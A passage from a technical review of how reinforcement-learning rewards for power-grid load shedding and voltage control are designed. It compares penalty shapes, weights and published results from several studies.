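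In one example from the larger grid, PARS scored −824, the optimiser −877, PPO −927 and the relays −21,902. PARS also shed the least load. The first three totals are close, so the main difference is between controllers that avoid the late penalty and those that don't. No term in the reward is positive, so the relays' total means the penalty applied at most twice.

### Adding a safety term

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, added an adaptive penalty. At each step, the agent receives

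standard reward + λf

where f is positive if every voltage is within a safe band and negative otherwise. After each round of training, the weight λ doubles if any simulation left the band and halves if none did.

The researchers trained agents with and without the extra term on the 39-bus grid, using longer faults than the earlier papers. They then simulated a 0.15-second fault at bus 4. Without the term, voltage at three of the four monitored buses failed to reach 0.9 per unit within half a second, and at two it also failed to reach 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. With the term, all four buses met the standard. The agent trained with the term also did better after a fault at a bus where it had never trained.

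One agent met the standard, so the limits were feasible. Vu and colleagues do not report the two policies' scores on the standard reward or the amount of load shed. It is therefore unclear whether the other agent trained poorly or its reward weights favoured leaving the voltage low. It is also unclear whether the improvement came from shedding more load or from shedding it earlier and in better places.

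The formula for f suggests that shedding more is a possibility. From 1.5 seconds after the fault clears, it is

f = 0.275² − (V − 1.225)²

for the bus whose voltage V is furthest from 1.225. This is zero at 0.95 and at 1.5, and largest at 1.225, which is 22.5% above the nominal voltage. Raising the worst bus from 1.00 to 1.05 increases f from 0.025 to 0.045, although a voltage of 1.00 is already ideal. Shedding load raises the voltage, so the agent earns a bonus for disconnecting customers after the grid has recovered.

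The size of this incentive depends on λ, which the paper does not report, and λ shrinks in every round without a violation. There is no evidence that the agent exploited the incentive. A simple fix would be to cap f at zero, so that the term penalises unsafe voltages without rewarding high ones.

### A reward without weights

Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid tuning altogether. Their reward at each step is

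the total voltage shortfall, as a negative percentage, if the standard is broken, and otherwise the percentage of load still connected

The reward is always negative in the first case and zero or higher in the second, so meeting the standard always scores higher within a step. This is the Replacement form from optimal power flow, and it needs no offset because the percentage of connected load cannot fall below zero.

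The agent could shed load in 10% blocks at four buses, once per second. The table gives the results of 2,000 tests on each of two grids. The success rate is the share of tests that met the standard.

| Grid | Controller | Success rate | Load still connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-area grid | Agent | 98.40% | 88.54% |
| Two-area grid | Relays | 0.75% | 81.22% |
| 68 buses | Agent | 89.15% | 93.82% |
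| 68 buses | Relays | 0% | 85.55% |

The agent kept more customers connected than the relays did and met the standard far more often. But the relays almost never succeed, so they are again a weak baseline, and the paper does not compare the agent with an optimiser.

As printed, the formula counts the standard as broken only if every bus is below its limit, so an agent trained on that version could earn full credit by keeping a single bus within its limit. This is probably a misprint for "any bus". The definition of success has the same wording, and if it is read literally, it is hard to see how the relays could have failed in nearly every test.

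The reward has no explicit weights, but it still sets a tradeoff between shedding load and missing the standard. If one bus stays 0.001 below the standard, the step scores −0.1. Disconnecting every controllable customer scores 0, so it is the higher-scoring choice if no smaller disconnection would clear the shortfall.

When a violation is brief, the simulation length and the discount factor determine whether shedding load to avoid it improves the score. They set the trade-off that a penalty weight would otherwise set. If the four buses have equal loads, shedding 10% at one of them removes 2.5% of the total. This loses 2.5 points at each later step, or 35 over the remaining 14 seconds of a 15-second run. One second in violation loses the credit for connected load in that step, about 90 points, so shedding is worthwhile if it avoids the violation. Over a full minute without discounting, the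 same cut would lose nearly 150 points, and tolerating the violation would score better.

### What happens when the weight changes

Justin and Paternain (2024), in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weight directly, for a different kind of emergency. North American grids run at 60 hertz, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds generation. Their agent works on a 68-bus grid and sheds load until the grid could withstand every fault on a list. It can cut 5% of the load at any of seven buses in each step, for up to four steps. The reward is

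−(load shed) + λ if the grid is safe

The grid counts as safe if the frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz after each fault. The upper limit is there because shedding too much load pushes the frequency up.

The researchers tested each agent on 100 cases that were unsafe at the start. The table shows averages over five training runs. The load-shed value appears to be the sum of the fractions shed at the seven buses, so its maximum would be 1.4.

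| Weight λ | Cases made safe | Load shed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.5% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 89.6% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 92.2% | 0.63 |

Raising the weight made more cases safe, but each additional safe case required shedding more load. Going from 0 to 1 made 21 more cases safe and shed an extra 0.16 of load. Going from 10 to 20 made fewer than three more cases safe and shed an extra 0.05, which is within the variation between training runs.

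In the first row, λ = 0, so the agent receives no reward for safety and its highest-scoring policy is never to shed load. It still shed 0.32 and made more than half the cases safe, so training had not reached that policy. This failure improved safety, because a fully trained agent would have left every case unsafe.

Poor learning probably explains part of the trend at higher weights too. If the reward measures load in the same units as the table, any λ above 1.4 makes safety outweigh even the largest possible cut, ignoring discounting. The best policy is then the same at 2, 10 and 20, and it sheds just enough load in every case that shedding can save. The rise from 79% to 92% would therefore come from a stronger training signal, and the additional cases may have needed the extra load shed. Some of the remaining 8% may be impossible to save. The researchers could have checked this by shedding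 the maximum at all seven buses and counting the cases that stayed unsafe.

The amount of load shed also depends on the simulator used in training. Training with full simulation took about 125 hours, so the researchers mostly replaced it with a classifier that predicts whether the grid is safe. At λ = 10, agents trained with full simulation made 87% of cases safe and shed 0.48. Under the same reward, agents trained with one of the classifiers, a standard neural network, made 91% safe but shed 0.74, about 50% more.

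## Voltage penalties and their shape

Voltage emergencies after a fault last seconds. Local networks with many solar panels have a milder problem that recurs on sunny days. Voltages climb too high around noon, when the panels export power, and sag in the evening, when demand peaks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) chose this problem for *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* partly because a failure does less harm here than in other grid tasks. Their comparison of penalty shapes is still useful.

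### How solar power raises the voltage

For a single line between a substation and a customer, Wang and colleagues give an approximation that amounts to

voltage rise = (r·P + x·Q)/V

P and Q are the active and reactive power that the customer sends towards the substation, r and x are the line's resistance and reactance, and V is the customer's voltage. When the customer's panels produce more power than the customer uses, P is positive and the voltage rises. The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which makes Q negative.

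The line loss is roughly r(P² + Q²), so reactive power adds to the loss whichever way it flows. In an invented example, a line has r = 0.03 and x = 0.02, a customer exports 2 units of active power, and the substation is at 1.00 per unit. The figures below use V = 1 in the formula.

| Reactive power absorbed | Customer's voltage | Line loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.128 |
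| 1 | 1.04 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.390 |

Bringing the voltage back to a limit of 1.05 adds about 6% to the loss, while bringing it back to nominal more than triples the loss. Distribution lines have a high resistance compared with their reactance, so it takes a lot of reactive power to cancel the effect of a little active power on the voltage. The inverter may not be able to supply that much. Inverters in the 2021 study have 20% more capacity than their panels' peak output, which at full sun leaves room for reactive power equal to about two thirds of the active power. On the example line, that would lower the voltage only to about 1.03.

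If the same customer draws 1 unit of active and 0.5 units of reactive power in the evening, the voltage falls to 0.96 and the loss is 0.0375. An inverter that supplies the 0.5 units of reactive power raises the voltage to 0.97 and cuts the loss to 0.030. Voltage and losses improve together until the inverter covers the local reactive demand. Beyond that point, raising the voltage further increases losses.

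### The shapes compared

Wang and colleagues made each inverter an agent and gave all of them the same reward:

−(average voltage penalty over all buses) − α × (average reactive power per inverter)

The second term is a cheap stand-in for losses, and the team set α to 0.1. The permitted band runs from 0.95 to 1.05. The team tried three voltage penalties:

- the absolute deviation from nominal, |V − 1|, which earlier work used most;
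- the squared deviation, (V − 1)²;
- a bowl of their own design, which is 2|V − 1| − 0.095 outside the band and 0.04 − 0.01·N(V) inside it, where N is the bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

The table adds two shapes that are flat inside the band. The step is a fixed penalty (here 1) for any violation, and the ramp is a penalty equal to the distance beyond the limit. The last column shows the voltage that earns the highest reward on the example line if each unit of reactive power lowers the reward by 0.01 and the inverter has spare capacity.

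| Penalty | At 1.00 | At 1.04 | At 1.06 | Best-scoring voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Absolute | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Squared | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0036 | 1.06 |
| Bowl | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.025 | 1.05 |

The outcome depends on how steeply each penalty changes with voltage. One unit of reactive power moves the voltage by 0.02. Under the absolute penalty, this always adds 0.02 to the reward, while the penalty for using the reactive power subtracts only 0.01. The best policy therefore absorbs more reactive power until the voltage reaches 1.00, by which point the loss has more than tripled. An agent that learned this policy would have optimised its reward correctly but wasted energy correcting a voltage that was acceptable at 1.05.

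The squared penalty has the opposite fault. At a voltage of 1.06, a unit of reactive power reduces the penalty by only about 0.0024, so the agent doesn't correct the violation. The bowl-shaped penalty is steep outside the voltage band, where a unit reduces it by 0.04, and shallow inside, where a unit reduces it by at most 0.0035. The best policy under the bowl-shaped penalty therefore corrects the voltage only as far as the limit.

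The step and the ramp also put the best policy at 1.05, so in theory they do as well as the bowl. They are weaker in training because an agent that holds the voltage at 1.04 gets the same penalty as one that holds it at 1.00, so its reward doesn't indicate that it is near the limit. The step is also flat beyond the limit, so an agent at 1.08 gains nothing by reducing the voltage to 1.06.

A penalty's weight matters as well as its shape. Multiplying the squared penalty by five would bring the voltage on the example line to 1.05, the same as with the bowl. But on a line with half the reactance, that weight would allow voltages up to 1.10, while the bowl would still keep the voltage within the limit.

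### Results from 2021

Wang and colleagues tested the three shapes on networks of 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 inverters. They ran seven learning algorithms on three years of Portuguese demand and Belgian solar data at three-minute steps. For each shape, the table gives the median of the seven algorithms' final test results. "In band" is the share of steps in which every bus was within the limits, and losses are apparently in megawatts. The droop rule here sets each inverter's reactive power according to how far its own voltage is from nominal. The optimiser is a conventional optimal power flow solver that minimises losses.

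| Controller | 33 buses, in band | 33 buses, loss | 141 buses, in band | 141 buses, loss | 322 buses, in band | 322 buses, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute penalty | 90.3% | 0.071 | 77.3% | 1.53 | 40.0% | 0.102 |
| Squared penalty | 75.0% | 0.071 | 67.1% | 1.35 | 51.1% | 0.081 |
| Bowl penalty | 85.4% | 0.077 | 75.0% | 1.45 | 43.2% | 0.098 |
| No control | 70.6% | 0.069 | 37.9% | 0.96 | 32.1% | 0.038 |
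| Droop rule | 100% | 0.082 | 100% | 1.52 | 99.4% | 0.061 |
| Optimiser | 100% | 0.056 | 100% | 0.82 | 86.8% | 0.057 |

The 141-bus results match the calculation. The absolute penalty kept voltages in the band most often but lost the most energy, the squared penalty kept them there least often but lost the least, and the bowl fell in between. On 33 buses, the bowl did worse than the absolute penalty on both measures. On 322 buses, the squared penalty performed best, and the team suggests that gentler slopes suit a large number of agents. They recommend the absolute penalty for the smallest network, the bowl for the middle one and the squared penalty for the largest.

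That ranking is weak evidence about the effect of shape alone, because every shape used the same α. At a voltage of 1.06 per unit, the squared penalty is about a seventeenth of the absolute one, so switching shapes also changed how much reactive power mattered relative to voltage. A fairer test would tune α separately for each shape.

The algorithm often mattered more than the shape. With the absolute penalty on 322 buses, algorithms kept voltages in the band for anywhere from 30% to 78% of the time. Two multi-agent versions of PPO did especially badly. On 33 buses they kept voltages in the band for 65% to 72% of steps, about the same as no control, and roughly doubled the losses. They removed nearly all the low voltages but pushed about 4% to 5% of buses above the upper limit, compared with 1.2% without control. Under the absolute penalty, their average deviation from nominal still fell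 from 0.021 to 0.015, so the voltage part of their reward improved even though the network spent no more time within its limits.

However, most of the shortfall looks like poor learning. On 141 buses, the droop rule had an average deviation of 0.009, while no trained agent got below 0.015, and the rule's losses matched those of a typical agent trained on the absolute penalty. The rule would therefore probably have outscored the agents on their own reward. A small deviation is the wrong goal anyway, since the optimiser let voltages vary within the band, with an average deviation of 0.021, and lost 46% less energy than the droop rule.

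On a winter day on the largest network, the agents lowered a voltage that needed no correction almost to the lower limit, which increased losses. On summer evenings on the two smaller networks, they lost control of some buses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned mainly to handle strong sunshine, because the training data contained more of it.

Later work has moved away from choosing a fixed shape and weight. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) models the limits as explicit constraints and reports experiments that support this approach. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with an adaptive penalty, but this penalty can still adjust only in response to violations.

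### A penalty that almost never applied

PowerZooJax's twelve-device task tests voltage control on a 141-bus feeder, the same standard layout that Wang and colleagues adapted. Four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads each have their own agent. Each agent observes the voltages at its own bus and four nearby buses, a three-number summary of the whole network and the state of its device. The shared reward is minus the total line loss, and the permitted voltage band is 0.94 to 1.06 per unit.

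Pan and colleagues trained PPO agents with a voltage penalty weight of either 4 or 8, then tested them on ordinary days and on the same days with a narrower voltage band of 0.96 to 1.04. The results are averages over five runs, each tested on 30 days of 48 half-hour steps.

| Method | Loss | Violation steps per day, normal band | Violation steps per day, narrower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, weight 4 | 0.1974 MW | 0 | 4.91 |
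| PPO, weight 8 | 0.1974 MW | 0 | 4.91 |
| Droop rule | 0.2031 MW | 0 | 5.97 |
| Adaptive-penalty PPO | 0.2051 MW | 0.0067 | 7.94 |
| No control | 0.2052 MW | 0 | 8.73 |

Doubling the weight changed nothing. The two sets of agents also differed in how strongly training encouraged random exploration, which made no visible difference either.

The bottom row shows why. The ordinary test days had no violations even with every device idle, so the training days, which represent the same routine conditions, probably had almost none. Training compares the actions an agent tries and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If none of those actions causes a violation, the penalty is zero for all of them, whether the weight is 4 or 8. Even a much larger weight would have taught the agents no more about voltage, unless their random exploration happened to cause violations.

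A larger weight might not have helped even if violations had been common. If the weight multiplies the number of buses outside the band, one bus outside for one step subtracts 4 from the reward. The agents reduce losses by a total of 0.0078 megawatts per step, so a single violation cancels more than ten days of savings. Both weights would already have been high enough for almost any violation to reduce the reward more than it could increase it.

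The agents nevertheless cut violations under the narrower band by 44%. This was a by-product of reducing losses, as it was on the 33-bus feeder where PPO curtailed demand. No bus rose above 1.000 per unit in any of the five test conditions, even when Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity, so the feeder behaved like the evening case on the example line. Supplying reactive power close to the customers both lowered losses and raised the low voltages. The agents also reduced violations when demand was higher, from 0.93 steps per day without control to 0.23.

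This result is weak evidence of how the agents would handle a sunny noon, when the two goals conflict. The 2021 study used the same 141-bus network layout but with solar panels rated at four times peak demand, which made it a much harder test. Without control, at least one bus was outside that study's slightly narrower voltage band in 62% of steps.

The adaptive-penalty agents barely improved on no control, with statistically indistinguishable losses and only 9% fewer violations under the narrower band. The lack of violations cannot fully explain this, because the fixed-weight agents also had no voltage signal and still learned to reduce losses.

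One possible cause is that a single adaptive weight covered voltage violations, line overloads and a "resource" cost. The resource cost applies when an inverter curtails available solar power or a battery reaches its charge limits, which can happen even on a day with perfect voltages. This cost could have raised the shared weight and discouraged the agents from using their devices. Pan and colleagues do report that these agents used both active and reactive power more cautiously. Running the method with a separate weight for each kind of violation would test this explanation.

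### Starting the penalty inside the band

Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, identify the same difficulty with household batteries. Voltages stay within limits most of the time, so an agent gets little guidance from either a step or a ramp penalty. They therefore apply the penalty a set margin before the limit. With a limit of 1.05 and a margin of 0.01, for example, the step penalty would begin at 1.04.

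In PowerZooJax's task, a margin of 0.02 on each side would narrow the normal voltage band to the test band. Without control, voltages left the test band in 18% of steps, so an agent trained with the margin would incur the penalty several times a day, and the penalty's weight would start to affect its training.

A margin also has a drawback, since the agent uses its battery when the voltage is not at risk of breaking a limit. Liu's agents have another reason to overuse their batteries. Each trains alone on its own smart-meter data, but its voltage also depends on what its neighbours do. Liu and colleagues note that an agent that has to correct the voltage on its own learns overly large charging and discharging actions. When several such agents respond to the same high voltage at once, they can overshoot and cause new violations.

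The controller enforces voltage limits outside the reward. After the agents choose their actions, it scales those actions down, and a small optimisation then changes them as little as needed to keep the estimated voltages within limits. Training on each home's own data took about a third as long as training on a full network model, although the final rewards differed by about 30%.

The discount factor is 0.5 with 15-minute steps, so a violation an hour away counts for about 6% of an immediate one, and an agent controlling a battery has almost no incentive to save charge for the evening peak. The paper's general formula for centrally trained agents appears to contain a misprint. It measures distance from the upper voltage limit instead of from nominal, so with a band of 0.95 to 1.05 it would penalise an acceptable voltage of 0.97 but not a violation at 1.08. An agent trained on the formula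 as printed would learn to keep voltages too high. The formula for local agents does not have this problem.

### Language models and reward design

*RL2* uses a language model to turn a distribution network's written safety requirements into penalty functions. The language model then revises their form and parameters over several rounds, based on the agent's performance in training and testing.

Just over a year later, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, used the language model differently. In *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration*, it schedules slow equipment a day ahead, including a transformer that shifts the voltage of the whole network and capacitors that raise it locally. A reinforcement learning agent then adjusts the inverters during the day. Rules such as a daily cap on transformer adjustments are easy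 to state in words, but building them into an agent requires penalties or restrictions that slow training. The team also argues that a single reward number gives an agent little guidance. When voltages are low everywhere, raising the transformer setting is the obvious response, yet an agent needs many trials to discover it.

Their stated objective is still the total absolute deviation from nominal, the same penalty shape that led to wasted reactive power on the example line. It has no term for losses, so on its own it would reward correcting a voltage of 1.04 however much energy was lost.

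The clearest published results for automated reward design on a grid come from a line-loading task, not a voltage one. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares several reward-search methods by testing the best reward from each on 16 four-week scenarios on a small transmission grid. Its own method completed the most scenarios, ShinkaEvolve completed a few, and the others completed none. The official score depends on whether the grid survives, so a good reward has to signal at every step how far the lines are from their limits.

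A voltage penalty has to do the same with distance from the limit. An automated search can find such a penalty only if its test scenarios include violations. On PowerZooJax's ordinary days, every penalty that is flat inside the band would result in zero violations, whatever its weight or shape, so the search would have no basis for choosing between them.
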